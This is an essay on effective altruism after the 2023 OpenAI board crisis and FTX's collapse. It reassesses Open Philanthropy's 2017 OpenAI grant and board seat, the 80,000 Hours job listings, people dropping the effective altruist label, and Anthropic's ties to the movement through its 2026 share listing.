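After the board crisis, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on LessWrong, asked whether effective altruists should play politics better or be more principled. He posted the question on 2 December 2023 in a thread started by Salter (2023), *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*. He also considered a mixture of the two, and the possibility that they had been in a weak position and had done as well as anyone could expect.

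Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that the board was in a weak position, in a reply that received 117 karma, compared with 17 for the question. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited its staff, helped design a board that could fire him and refused shares. The directors had good reason to trust him, because a man who wanted total control would hardly have given it away. Gwern thought Altman had been sincere but felt "giver's remorse" once OpenAI became far more valuable than anyone had imagined. The directors could do little then, because they had only the power he had given them.

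Ryan Carey, another forum member, doubted that Altman had ever knowingly given people worried about AI close to a majority on the board. He thought they gained a majority only because other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Gwern replied that they had come close several times in earlier years. On either view, the directors' position was fragile, and they could have noticed this long before November 2023.

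Dai suggested several things they could have done with more foresight. If Altman had set up the board because he did not trust his future self, they could have asked him to say so publicly, so that people would understand if the board ever had to act. They could have hired advisers who knew company politics. Effective altruists could have refused to support him and criticised OpenAI from outside, or supported him on the public condition that they stayed free to criticise. OpenAI could also have promised its staff the same freedom. Dai wrote this five months before Piper revealed the agreements that kept former employees quiet.

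The best of these ideas are both more principled and more politically effective, because a condition that everyone knows about is honest and much harder for a chief executive to abandon. But it has to be set at the start, while he still wants something in return for accepting it.

Much of this was not new. When someone asked on the forum what to learn from Altman's conduct, one commenter, also drawing on FTX, advised against relying on a single person's ability to resist money, power and fame. The commenter added that a leader of about 30 has not had time to build much of a record. Someone objected that people would have agreed with this in 2015. They probably would have, but it is easy to agree with such a principle before a generous donor or a talented founder comes along.

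Dai later favoured outside pressure. He suggested making OpenAI "toxic to invest in or do business with", so that other AI companies would have a reason to govern themselves better. He also warned against over-correcting by focusing on Altman and forgetting the other companies. People still disagree about whether the community should get better at politics or engage in it less.

### Check before lending trust, document before acting

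Most of the conflict between Alexander's lists disappears if people require different amounts of evidence for different actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trusting a dishonest donor is 20 times as bad as going to the trouble of checking one. The check is then worth making whenever the chance of dishonesty is above 5%. But if publicly accusing an honest person does as much harm as exposing a dishonest one does good, the accuser should be more than 50% sure. A 10% chance of dishonesty would therefore justify checking the donor's accounts, but it would be far too low to justify calling the donor a fraud.

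After FTX, the lesson about speaking up should mainly apply before anyone lends a person money, gives them a board seat or vouches for them. One early proposal in *How could we have avoided this?* was to discourage billionaires from publicly advocating for the movement. Someone replied that Moskovitz also wrote about effective altruism often, but attracted less attention because he did nothing outrageous. This suggests that the movement should worry more about how much it vouches for a donor than about whether he speaks for it.

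Early checks also spare people from having to accuse anyone. A commenter in the same discussion, possibly the one who had become warier after FTX's collapse, thought the movement tolerated abstract criticism much better than accusations against a named person. If so, telling members to be braver won't achieve much, and appointing someone to receive doubts privately and look into them would help more.

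The lessons about boards hardly conflict. FTX had no working board, and OpenAI's board lost to Altman within five days, so it was hardly too strong. One of Alexander's readers argued that a weak board is better than none but will lose to whoever funds the organization. MacAskill accepted both points. He wanted people to look at how AI companies are governed, and added that recent events showed "how hard it is to get governance right".

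It is harder to say whether the crises teach opposite lessons about publicity. After FTX collapsed, lawyers who feared lawsuits advised people to keep quiet, whereas OpenAI's directors needed the support of hundreds of employees the same weekend as the firing. Even so, silence damaged trust both times, and MacAskill wrote in 2024 that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what he and others should have said. Directors who plan to fire someone can at least choose the date and prepare an explanation beforehand.

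Documentation would have helped OpenAI's directors most. When the company announced Altman's return to the board, a commenter in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought he had won but that his reputation had taken "a large hit". The complaints could evidently persuade people, but the public heard the details only after he was back in charge. Gathering evidence would have carried some risk, but Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, long enough to check second-hand stories and ask Murati whether she would stand by what she had told him.

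## The OpenAI grant and board seat judged again

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. In connection with the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he served before Helen Toner joined. The grant and board seat were the best-known case of the inside strategy, and the board crisis revived an older argument about whether they had been a mistake.

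### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky would visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to argue for alignment research where it looked promising and for serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped working with a leading AI developer would make safety research more respectable and create better jobs for people who wanted to do it.

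The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in AI safety. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only tried to reduce the risks. This forecast of OpenAI's importance turned out to be very accurate. Open Philanthropy also expected that being close to OpenAI would help it respond to events nobody could plan for.

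Other parts of the reasoning look weaker. Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself, and did not discuss whether its money might speed up dangerous AI. It also had close ties to the people it was funding. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but it also wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind based largely on its technical advisers' views, without saying whether Amodei and Christiano were among those it had asked.

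### The missing review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. The main questions would be whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risk and whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping it become one.

In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (2022) reported in July 2022 finding no such review on Open Philanthropy's website or the EA Forum. Magnuson guessed from the absence of further grants that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that the grants had stopped because OpenAI had created a profit-making company in 2019 and could now get money elsewhere. Nobody in the discussion could point to a review, and none seems to have been published since. One may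 still exist, because Open Philanthropy had said it planned to carry out a review but not that it would publish it.

Karnofsky did defend the grant publicly in January 2023, when Patel asked him about it in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but didn't accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. The published transcript is contradictory about his overall verdict, but he probably meant that this was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants.

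### Fowler's charge

In 2024 Stephen Fowler, a LessWrong member, argued that the grant had been a plain mistake from the start. He thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and that this had always been likely because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. He wanted everyone who had helped recommend the grant, including Karnofsky and Christiano, kept away from decisions about AI safety. He also wanted outsiders to re-examine the other major decisions these people had made.

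Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that to condemn the people who made the grant, Fowler had to show that it was obviously bad at the time, not just that OpenAI had turned out badly. Shlegeris thought Fowler had not come close. The grant was meant to gain influence over OpenAI's governance. When the board fired Altman, prediction markets showed a real chance that he would stay out. If he had, Shlegeris argued, nobody would now be calling the grant's effect on governance underwhelming.

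Fowler answered that Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI much better than the average person betting on a website. But those bettors knew how the company had developed over the following six years, which no grantmaker could have known in 2017. If even they could not tell who would win, it is hard to call the outcome obvious. However, Shlegeris's point covers only the fight over Altman's job. Fowler's worry about profit applied to everything OpenAI would do, and even if the board had won in November 2023, it would still have needed billions of dollars from investors.

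Fowler also withdrew part of his case after a reader corrected him. He had read the 2017 announcement as sympathetic to giving powerful AI away to everyone, but the reader quoted the passage in which Open Philanthropy explained that it had disagreed with OpenAI about this.

One commenter proposed judging the decision by whether people had objected at the time. Another said they had publicly opposed the inside strategy since 2018, predicting that bad incentives and conflicts of interest would make it fail. Their opposition began a year after the grant but long before ChatGPT, so it did not depend on hindsight. But it does not show that the mistake was obvious, since well-informed people disagreed then and some still defended the strategy in 2024.

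### How much the money mattered

To show that $30 million was a lot of money for OpenAI, Fowler cited Wikipedia's figure that the organisation spent $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, on cloud computing in 2017. This implies total spending of about $31.6 million, so the grant's yearly instalment of $10 million was worth 32% of it. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list total expenses of $28.7 million, which raises the share to 35%. In 2018 expenses rose to $51.5 million, and the same instalment would have covered 19%. OpenAI received about $117 million in contributions from 2017 to 2019. If Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, it supplied roughly a quarter of that.

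Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, had already defended it on the EA Forum. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have either run low on money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or received more from its other donors. He remembered Altman as relaxed, inviting Open Philanthropy to join but not pressing it. He even hoped that the grant had slowed AI down.

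The filings partly support him. At the end of 2018 OpenAI had net assets of only $2.2 million. Without the $20 million that Open Philanthropy was due to have paid by then, it would have had to spend less or find the money elsewhere. $20 million covered nearly five months of spending at the 2018 rate, so OpenAI might have gone to investors some months earlier.

A forum member objected that without the grant, OpenAI might have had less to show those investors. They compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. On these invented odds, the $117 million that OpenAI received would pay for 117 draws, with a 69% chance of at least one success. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it would pay for 87 draws, with a 58% chance. The objector acknowledged that losing $30 million would make almost no difference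 if OpenAI had $1 billion available.

Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors pay for an exciting story and small signs of progress. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on "up to $1B" promised by its first donors, including Elon Musk. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk urged OpenAI's founders to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018.

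So Open Philanthropy's money was harder to replace than Moskovitz suggested. Even so, it seems unlikely to have changed OpenAI's progress by more than several months, and it could have either slowed or sped up that progress.

### What Karnofsky did with the seat

The benefits are even harder to measure than the speed-up. Moskovitz, who was unsure what he could legally share, wrote that Karnofsky had kept raising safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another forum member recalled someone at Open Philanthropy saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that she couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement.

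One of the few details to emerge comes from court emails covered in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Shivon Zilis, who later joined the board, reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards profit. If this third-hand account is true, Karnofsky objected to the most important change in OpenAI's structure during his time there, and OpenAI made the change anyway.

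The most enthusiastic defence dates from before the board crisis. In July 2023, Remmelt (2023) asked in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* what the community's support for AI companies had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He wrote that he would consider it an amazingly good trade if the grant made the race to build AI 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. Neither he nor Nick Laing, another forum member, had a way to measure these percentages, but Laing guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, though he was so unsure that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

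Someone else thought the grant had already succeeded, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to a new alignment team. Will Aldred pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years, while the amount companies used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the amount used for training would be 311 times as large after four years, and 20% of the original amount would be less than 0.1% of it. By the following summer, the promise was no longer evidence that the grant had succeeded. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, noted that OpenAI had given the team far less than it promised and had disbanded it when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left.

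Another view was that $30 million for a board seat had been reasonable and that the mistake was losing the seat. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Toner joined the same year. One commenter was surprised that the community had not fought harder to keep its influence on the board, possibly its most valuable asset.

Open Philanthropy probably could not have insisted on this. Karnofsky told Patel that the grant had secured a seat for "a few years", to help with governance at an early stage. Toner and McCauley's influence in 2023 also owed a lot to chance. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 names nine directors, and three of them left the next year. Toner and McCauley's two votes counted for much more among six directors than among nine, but the grant had not secured that advantage.

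Moskovitz concluded from the crisis that it is very hard to remove a powerful person without a "smoking gun". He expected the movement to fail again at spotting and stopping possible scandals.

### Endorsement and recruits

When someone credited Altman with letting effective altruists onto the board, the LessWrong writer Eli Tyre replied that OpenAI had received a valuable endorsement from Open Philanthropy in return. He argued that the endorsement brought OpenAI talented recruits and helped to prevent an influential group from denouncing it. Had things gone differently, he suggested, effective altruists might have persuaded many people that trying to build human-level AI was wrong. In his account, OpenAI no longer needed their approval once it was rich and famous, and Altman moved to get rid of them.

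Tyre called this a first attempt at an explanation and admitted that he was far from the events. One reader thought Tyre was treating Altman as uniquely scheming. Another noted that Altman was only co-chair of the board in 2017 and became chief executive two years later. The origin of the grant also fits poorly with a deliberate plot. According to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and it was Open Philanthropy that then proposed the larger partnership.

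But OpenAI could benefit from the endorsement without having planned it. Open Philanthropy had said it hoped the partnership would make safety research more legitimate and improve careers in it. Encouraging people to do safety work at OpenAI would almost inevitably make OpenAI a more respectable place to work.

Greenblatt thought the recruits mattered much more than the money. He estimated that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up advanced AI by six months to three years, but he thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. If the grant was responsible for a tenth of their effect, a figure used here only for illustration, it sped up AI by between 18 days and almost four months. Greenblatt still guessed that their presence had been good overall, because of their safety research and their influence inside the company. The same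 estimate made Laing think even worse of the grant.

Fowler gave no figure for how many people joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy had supported it, relying instead on impressions from conferences and job boards. Habryka had made a similar claim about Lightcone's offices a year earlier, also without a figure.

### The question Karnofsky did not pursue

Tyre's argument depends on whether effective altruists would otherwise have criticised OpenAI more, which is impossible to measure. There are signs that the partnership made people more careful about what they said, or at least less curious. OpenAI's staff read Open Philanthropy's announcement of the grant before it came out. In 2022, two years before Piper revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, someone raised the subject with Karnofsky. He replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he had not signed one.

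*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former insiders who might have signed agreements not to criticize the company, records that he later confirmed he had not signed one, so he was free to speak. Critics complained that he could have asked his friends at the company or the remaining directors about the agreements. One critic suspected him of choosing his words to avoid confirming or denying anything. This is speculation, and he had already left the board. But he had joined it to oversee safety and governance, and an overseer needed to know about an agreement that kept departing safety researchers quiet.

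The list also included the possibility that Toner was bound by an agreement, but any such agreement had not stopped her from publicly accusing Altman.

### Blame or a post-mortem

Several people who thought the grant was a mistake still disliked Fowler's demand. One called it scapegoating and recommended the blameless post-mortem, a practice that Google's engineers borrowed from medicine and aviation. In such a review, investigators assume everyone meant well and acted on the information they had, and look for the causes of the failure. People who do not fear punishment are more willing to explain what they did. The commenter added that a field that removed its leaders after every mistake would always have inexperienced ones.

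The reply was that a blameless inquiry works when a manager is investigating employees. Karnofsky and Christiano had no such manager, and much of the field depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Nobody could make them take part in any inquiry, and a LessWrong post was unlikely to end their careers.

A third commenter worried that if leaders lost their jobs over bold grants that failed, other grantmakers would protect themselves by avoiding bold grants, since people rarely notice a good grant that nobody made. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious. Someone else suggested reducing this danger by looking at how leaders had treated their critics. Under this standard, a leader who made a wrong decision could be forgiven if they had admitted it was difficult and listened to objections, but not if they had used their influence to silence opponents.

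Open Philanthropy's record is mixed by this standard. It published its reasons for the grant in 2017, along with its personal ties to OpenAI and their earlier disagreement. But it also wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". A published review in 2020 would have answered many of the later questions while the people involved still remembered the details. It would also have let outsiders argue about its findings rather than Karnofsky's character.

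The overall merit of the inside strategy at OpenAI is still disputed. Its defenders can cite a real chance of influence at a company that became as important as they had predicted, but opponents can point to the loss of the board and the collapse of the alignment team. The strategy's benefits were mostly confidential, so even fair-minded critics had little to weigh against those failures.

### OpenAI jobs on the 80,000 Hours board

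The argument mattered in practice because 80,000 Hours was still advertising jobs at OpenAI. People had complained about this before. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an EA Forum post, reproduces a letter asking 80,000 Hours staff why they listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' behaviour. It also criticises the inclusion of some jobs in lobbying or engineering support. In September 2023, another critic had said their complaint about harmful jobs was mostly resolved after changes to the job board.

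Raemon reopened the question in July 2024, asking 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Raemon cited the broken promise of computing power, the agreements that silenced former staff, Toner's account of Altman's dishonesty, and the number of safety researchers who had left because they had lost confidence in the company. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there if they had a clear plan and could keep their own judgement, but argued that most readers of a public job board would not have that preparation.

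Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he no longer trusted it to put safety first. After the revelations that spring, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to computer security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer, and that even a reckless company should have good security because the world is safer if nobody steals its models.

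Raemon was willing to set aside the security jobs and focused on the others. OpenAI could call a job "alignment" when it mainly involved making models more useful, and Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one current listing was such a job. Barnes relied on the teams' descriptions of their work, which did not look like "straightforward lies", and said that if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, that would count against listing it. Raemon found this too trusting, since OpenAI had already broken a written promise about safety. That seems right, although OpenAI could at least fail a test based on published research.

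Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked what the listings added even if the jobs were good. She argued that anyone likely to contribute to AI safety would already have heard of OpenAI, so the listings would mostly affect people who were hesitating, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approved. This is a strong objection to the job board's usefulness, but it goes a little too far, because someone can know a company well without knowing that it has a particular vacancy.

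Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher and long-standing effective altruist, proposed separating employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse from those where only a particular job might be worthwhile. He thought readers would take any listing as partial approval, despite any caveats, but said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of them did. Habryka preferred blunt warnings. He compared the community to a rating agency and said people had trusted its view of Bankman-Fried, with terrible results. He thought a rating agency was useless if it could not give bad ratings. He drafted a notice comparing most work at OpenAI to a job at a tobacco company. Cotton-Barratt kept the comparison in his own version but made it much more tentative, partly out of courtesy and partly because he was less sure that OpenAI's work was harmful.

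80,000 Hours kept the listings and rewrote its disclaimer within two days of Raemon's post. Raemon said the new wording was better but still inadequate. Later that month Linda Linsefors, another forum member, looked for the disclaimer and could not find it.

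## Leaving, keeping and disowning the effective altruist label

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people in the AI safety community stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Some began to call themselves "EA adjacent", meaning that they knew people in the movement and shared some of its ideas but did not belong to it. Others avoided mentioning it. Nobody seems to have counted how many people did this, so explanations of their reasons rest on personal testimony and a few prominent cases.

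### Scandal and shame

Matt Reardon, a former 80,000 Hours adviser, offered a psychological explanation for why people call themselves "EA-adjacent" in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025). He observed that the phrase had spread among people who gladly called themselves effective altruists before FTX fell and had since changed neither their core beliefs nor their work. He thought some had learned to fear guilt by association while growing up during the culture wars, and others had taken timid advice from communications staff. Some had also privately defined an effective altruist as an overconfident, power-hungry utilitarian, so they could deny in good conscience that they were one.

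But Reardon attributed most of it to trauma. Some people had joined a student philosophy club and watched it grow within a decade into a movement with more than $40 billion. Then, in two or three days, the movement lost over half that money and its most famous member. Reardon argued that these people came to believe everyone blamed them, when most outsiders barely knew effective altruism existed.

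He did not mind people quietly dropping the label, but he objected to evasive answers to someone who already knew about the connection, because the evasion looks worse than the connection. He also saw a free-rider problem, since each person who leaves makes the label more embarrassing for those who stay. In the copy on the EA Forum, he describes the essay as "incomplete speculation".

He went too far when he wrote that the community could not have done anything to prevent FTX, and that people felt guilty only because effective altruism was the centre of their universe. Some leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried and vouched for him anyway. A contributor to *I'm less approving of the EA community now than before the FTX collapse* had objected to effective altruists treating FTX as something that "happened" to them when they had been closely involved. If that is right, some of the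 embarrassment was reasonable.

Readers of the essay had other explanations. One had stopped using the label before FTX collapsed, after insiders gave an unsatisfying response to a complaint about a prominent writer's politics. This reader suspected that many people felt betrayed by leaders who had missed or ignored the warnings about Bankman-Fried, and compared effective altruists to liberal Episcopalians, who might hesitate to call themselves Christian to someone who has only heard of Mormons. Another recalled that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes had avoided the label even before 2020, because effective altruism was supposed to be a question and not an identity.

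A third reader said they could not tell why they distanced themselves. They might be protecting their job prospects, trying to persuade the person in front of them, or just keeping track of status, and they expected to tell themselves the most flattering story. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on what anyone says about their own motives, including people who deny feeling shame.

### A field that needed the movement less

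Some people may also have dropped the label because they no longer needed it, rather than out of shame. In 2015, effective altruism was one of the few places where someone worried about AI could find colleagues and money. Ten years later, companies, governments and universities were hiring people to work on AI safety, many of whom had never been effective altruists. The label could even be a disadvantage. One person active in PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, used it less because the group wants supporters who do not share all of effective altruism's principles, but still explained the connection whenever anyone asked.

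OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. People who dropped the label in 2023 therefore had reason both to distance themselves from a scandal and to join a rapidly growing field, and the timing of their decision does little to show which mattered more.

It would be more informative to compare effective altruists who work on AI with those who work on malaria or farm animals. Both groups lived through FTX, but only the AI group had a booming new profession to move into. If both gave up the label at the same rate, scandal would be the better explanation. It would also help to look at how people describe their past, because someone who has simply moved on has little reason to play down having been a member. Another useful test would be to ask people who arrived after 2022 and so could not have been traumatised by the collapse. One of these newcomers said at their first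 meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist, because listeners would picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech.

The evidence on why AI safety people distanced themselves from the effective altruist label is mixed. In the FTX survey, people who prioritized long-term causes were less troubled than others, which is odd if shame was driving AI safety people in particular away. But they may have had more to lose from a bad reputation, since many wanted influence in governments and AI companies. The cause remains contested and probably differs from person to person.

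The growth of AI safety also drove away some people who worked on other things. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used to fund a yearly month-long fellowship where doctoral students from many fields studied how to do the most good. It now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI, and 80,000 Hours has also narrowed its focus towards AI. In 2026 a researcher outside AI wrote that their values had not changed, and agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time. But they had already spent years building a career in another field, often on the movement's advice, and no longer gained much from its conferences.

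One person replied that a job board for people who want to do good had listed 148 new roles in four days, only 10 of them explicitly in AI safety. This showed that there was still work outside AI, but it did not fully address the complaint, which was mostly about having nobody useful to talk to at the conferences.

### What Anthropic's president told Wired

Reardon's essay took its examples from a March 2025 Wired article about Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told the magazine that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

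burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, called it dishonest to suggest that there were no strong ties. The title adapts the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman. burner2 noted that Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, and that Askell used to be married to MacAskill. Amodei's brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had all been early investors.

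The list also covered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Its three members at the time were Robinson, the head of CEA; a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

burner2 did not want Anthropic to present itself as an effective altruist organisation, and would have been content with an acknowledgement that many people there were motivated by the movement's principles. But leaders who were evasive about facts that anyone could look up seemed less likely to be honest when the stakes were higher.

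Lorenzo Buonanno, another forum member, defended the two women. He thought they were declining to identify with a social community, not denying that they wanted to do good. He argued that signing a pledge more than ten years earlier did not make someone a member now, and pointed out that the 46th signatory had since given up on the movement. In a separate discussion, someone argued that friendships and shared employers are poor evidence of shared views. They gave the example of MIRI's former chief executive, who works at Open Philanthropy, and said nobody would conclude from this that Open Philanthropy agrees with the most committed rationalists.

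The most basic disagreement is about whether anyone should be building advanced AI. An Anthropic employee pointed out in the thread that much of the strongest opposition to the company came from people associated with effective altruism. The employee identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. They thought Anthropic was far closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than an actual effective altruist organisation. They also thought the quotations alone gave "a pretty misleading picture".

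The replies are right about identity, but burner2 had already granted that Amodei could call herself what she liked. The complaint was about the company's history, which does not depend on what its leaders call themselves. Amodei's claim not to be an expert is the hardest part to defend. One commenter found the couple's 2017 wedding page, which described both of them as excited about effective altruism. Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page, and one of them had seen several candidates turn down leadership jobs in the movement because they did not want the forum examining their private lives. Being married to an expert does not make someone an expert, and the article does not give the exact question she was answering. Still, a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic would have been misled.

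A commenter named Jason was surprised only by other people's surprise, saying that nearly every executive of a large corporation talks like this. Much of Anthropic's support among effective altruists rested on the hope that its leaders would be more candid than other executives. If Jason is right, the interview counts against that hope, but it is hardly evidence that Anthropic's leaders are less honest than their peers.

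*anormative's Quick takes* points out that Amodei later gave a warmer answer. She told TIME that she was like someone who agrees with parts of a political ideology but has no political affiliation. One reader suspected that the ridicule after the Wired article had made her earlier line impossible to maintain, but also thought the new description was more accurate. Her new answer was close to what Reardon had recommended. Others were open from the start. When Joe Carlsmith left for Anthropic in autumn 2025, he published a long account of his time at Open Philanthropy and his intentions in moving.

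Anthropic kept its distance from effective altruism, but hostile journalists still linked the two. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, described the movement's influence on Anthropic as previously "kept well hidden". That November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, still described the company as "born out of the effective altruist movement". Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that some of its newly rich employees were effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

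Two of these three writers made concealment part of their accusation, much as Reardon had warned. But they also dislike effective altruism itself, so openness might not have spared Anthropic much criticism. Reardon also overstated his case when he claimed that only effective altruists and a few critics in bad faith care about the label. He conceded this after someone objected that many people in Silicon Valley held FTX and the firing of Altman against the movement.

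### Those who kept the name

While people were arguing about the Wired article, Neel Nanda announced that he still identified as an effective altruist, not as "EA adjacent". He took FTX as a good reminder not to do "evil things for galaxy brained altruistic reasons", meaning reasons so clever that they lose touch with ordinary morality, but thought it had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good and act on them. MacAskill and Wiblin had taken a similar position in November 2022.

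One reader thanked Nanda and hoped a few more respected people would say the same. Another replied that FTX was not why they had lost their affinity with the movement. They had joined when Giving What We Can was a Facebook group of a few hundred people concerned entirely with global poverty, and wrote that the movement had since "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism". They expected its belief in the early arrival of human-level AI to destroy its credibility, and put the chance of such AI by 2030 at well under 0.1%. AI progress since that comment has made the figure very hard to defend, but this person had still joined a movement against poverty that became mainly about AI.

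In a 2025 essay, MacAskill argued that effective altruism should help society through the transition to advanced AI rather than fade away or retreat to its older causes. This gives people who work on AI a reason to keep the label. But it also adds urgency to the question from the researcher outside the field, who asked why anyone working on something else should belong to the movement if it has decided that AI is the answer.

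Reardon disputed that the matter was settled. He saw effective altruism as a place to compare the world's problems and form a view of them, and he did not want to judge people by their conclusions. He was planning local events, and one version would combine a reading with a sermon or a debate. He accepted that specialists had always learned more at conferences in their own field, and thought the movement was most useful to people choosing a career or trying to stay motivated. The movement had a larger role in 2022, when it also expected to fund much of the work.

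### Habryka's farewell

Oliver Habryka left openly, deactivating his EA Forum account in 2025 because he now thought commenting there had little point and did at least a bit of harm. He remembered an independent intellectual community that would follow "any internet weirdo" with good ideas, but wrote that it now belonged to "a closed-off set of leaders with little history of intellectual contributions" and that almost everyone who used to lead it had stepped back. He no longer believed that arguments on the forum could change AI safety research, AI policy or the movement's governance. He also wrote that people who tried to hold others accountable ended up miserable and lonely.

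Habryka's departure differed from the ones Reardon described. He was not hiding his past, and he had been one of the most persistent critics of how leaders dealt with FTX. He had lost trust in the people running the movement and no longer thought it useful to tell them so. He also advised the forum to leave CEA and raise its own money. He reckoned that the forum accounted for more than 3% of CEA's impact, and that 3% of CEA's budget would pay for a great team.

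Sarah Cheng, who was taking over the forum, disagreed that it had no influence. She knew of at least two cases in which someone with power outside the movement had acted on something they read there. She also thought that powerful people within the movement still read the forum and often felt unable to ignore criticism. Another commenter replied that this was bad if they reacted to criticism because it was popular and not because it was right.

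Cheng did not identify her two cases, so outsiders cannot check them. 80,000 Hours quickly changed its disclaimer about OpenAI jobs, which suggests that criticism could alter an organisation's wording, but Habryka had wanted much bigger changes.

### Remembering 2022

People who stayed and people who left now remember 2022 very differently. Reardon, in essays from 2025 and 2026, describes it as the movement's peak. He expects the movement to be great again, preferably under a new generation that eclipses its Oxford founders. The researcher outside AI also misses those years, for the more practical reason that there were more fellowships and grants than one person could apply for.

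In his 2024 reflections, MacAskill focuses on how readily he trusted people who seemed to be on the same side. Nanda, in his statement, treats the end of the year as a warning about conduct and does not discuss the boom. Habryka places the better days earlier, but he also recalls that in 2015 he and his colleagues at CEA "routinely deployed highly adversarial strategies" to control what people understood effective altruism to mean. The member who joined for global poverty looks back to about the same period, when AI was still a side topic.

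Reardon is right that the growth was real, but much of the wealth behind the optimism was the paper fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was taking his customers' deposits. This makes 2022 a poor standard for judging the movement's later health. Without FTX, the movement would have had far less money and perhaps fewer members, and it would not have grown on that scale.

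## Anthropic's wealth and the comparison with FTX

In December 2025, three years after FTX collapsed, effective altruists began to discuss Anthropic's wealth. The company was reportedly considering an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and many of its early employees shared the movement's outlook. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By then the company, its founders and its staff had promised charity about ten times Bankman-Fried's net worth in 2022, but recipients could not yet spend most of it.

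### FTX's stake and Anthropic's listing

FTX was one of Anthropic's biggest early investors. It paid $500 million for its shares in 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold them in two lots in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, when they made up almost 8% of the company. Anthropic has issued many new shares since, so the same holding would now be a smaller part of the company. But even a 2% stake would have been worth about $30 billion at the IPO price, nearly four times what FTX's customers lost.

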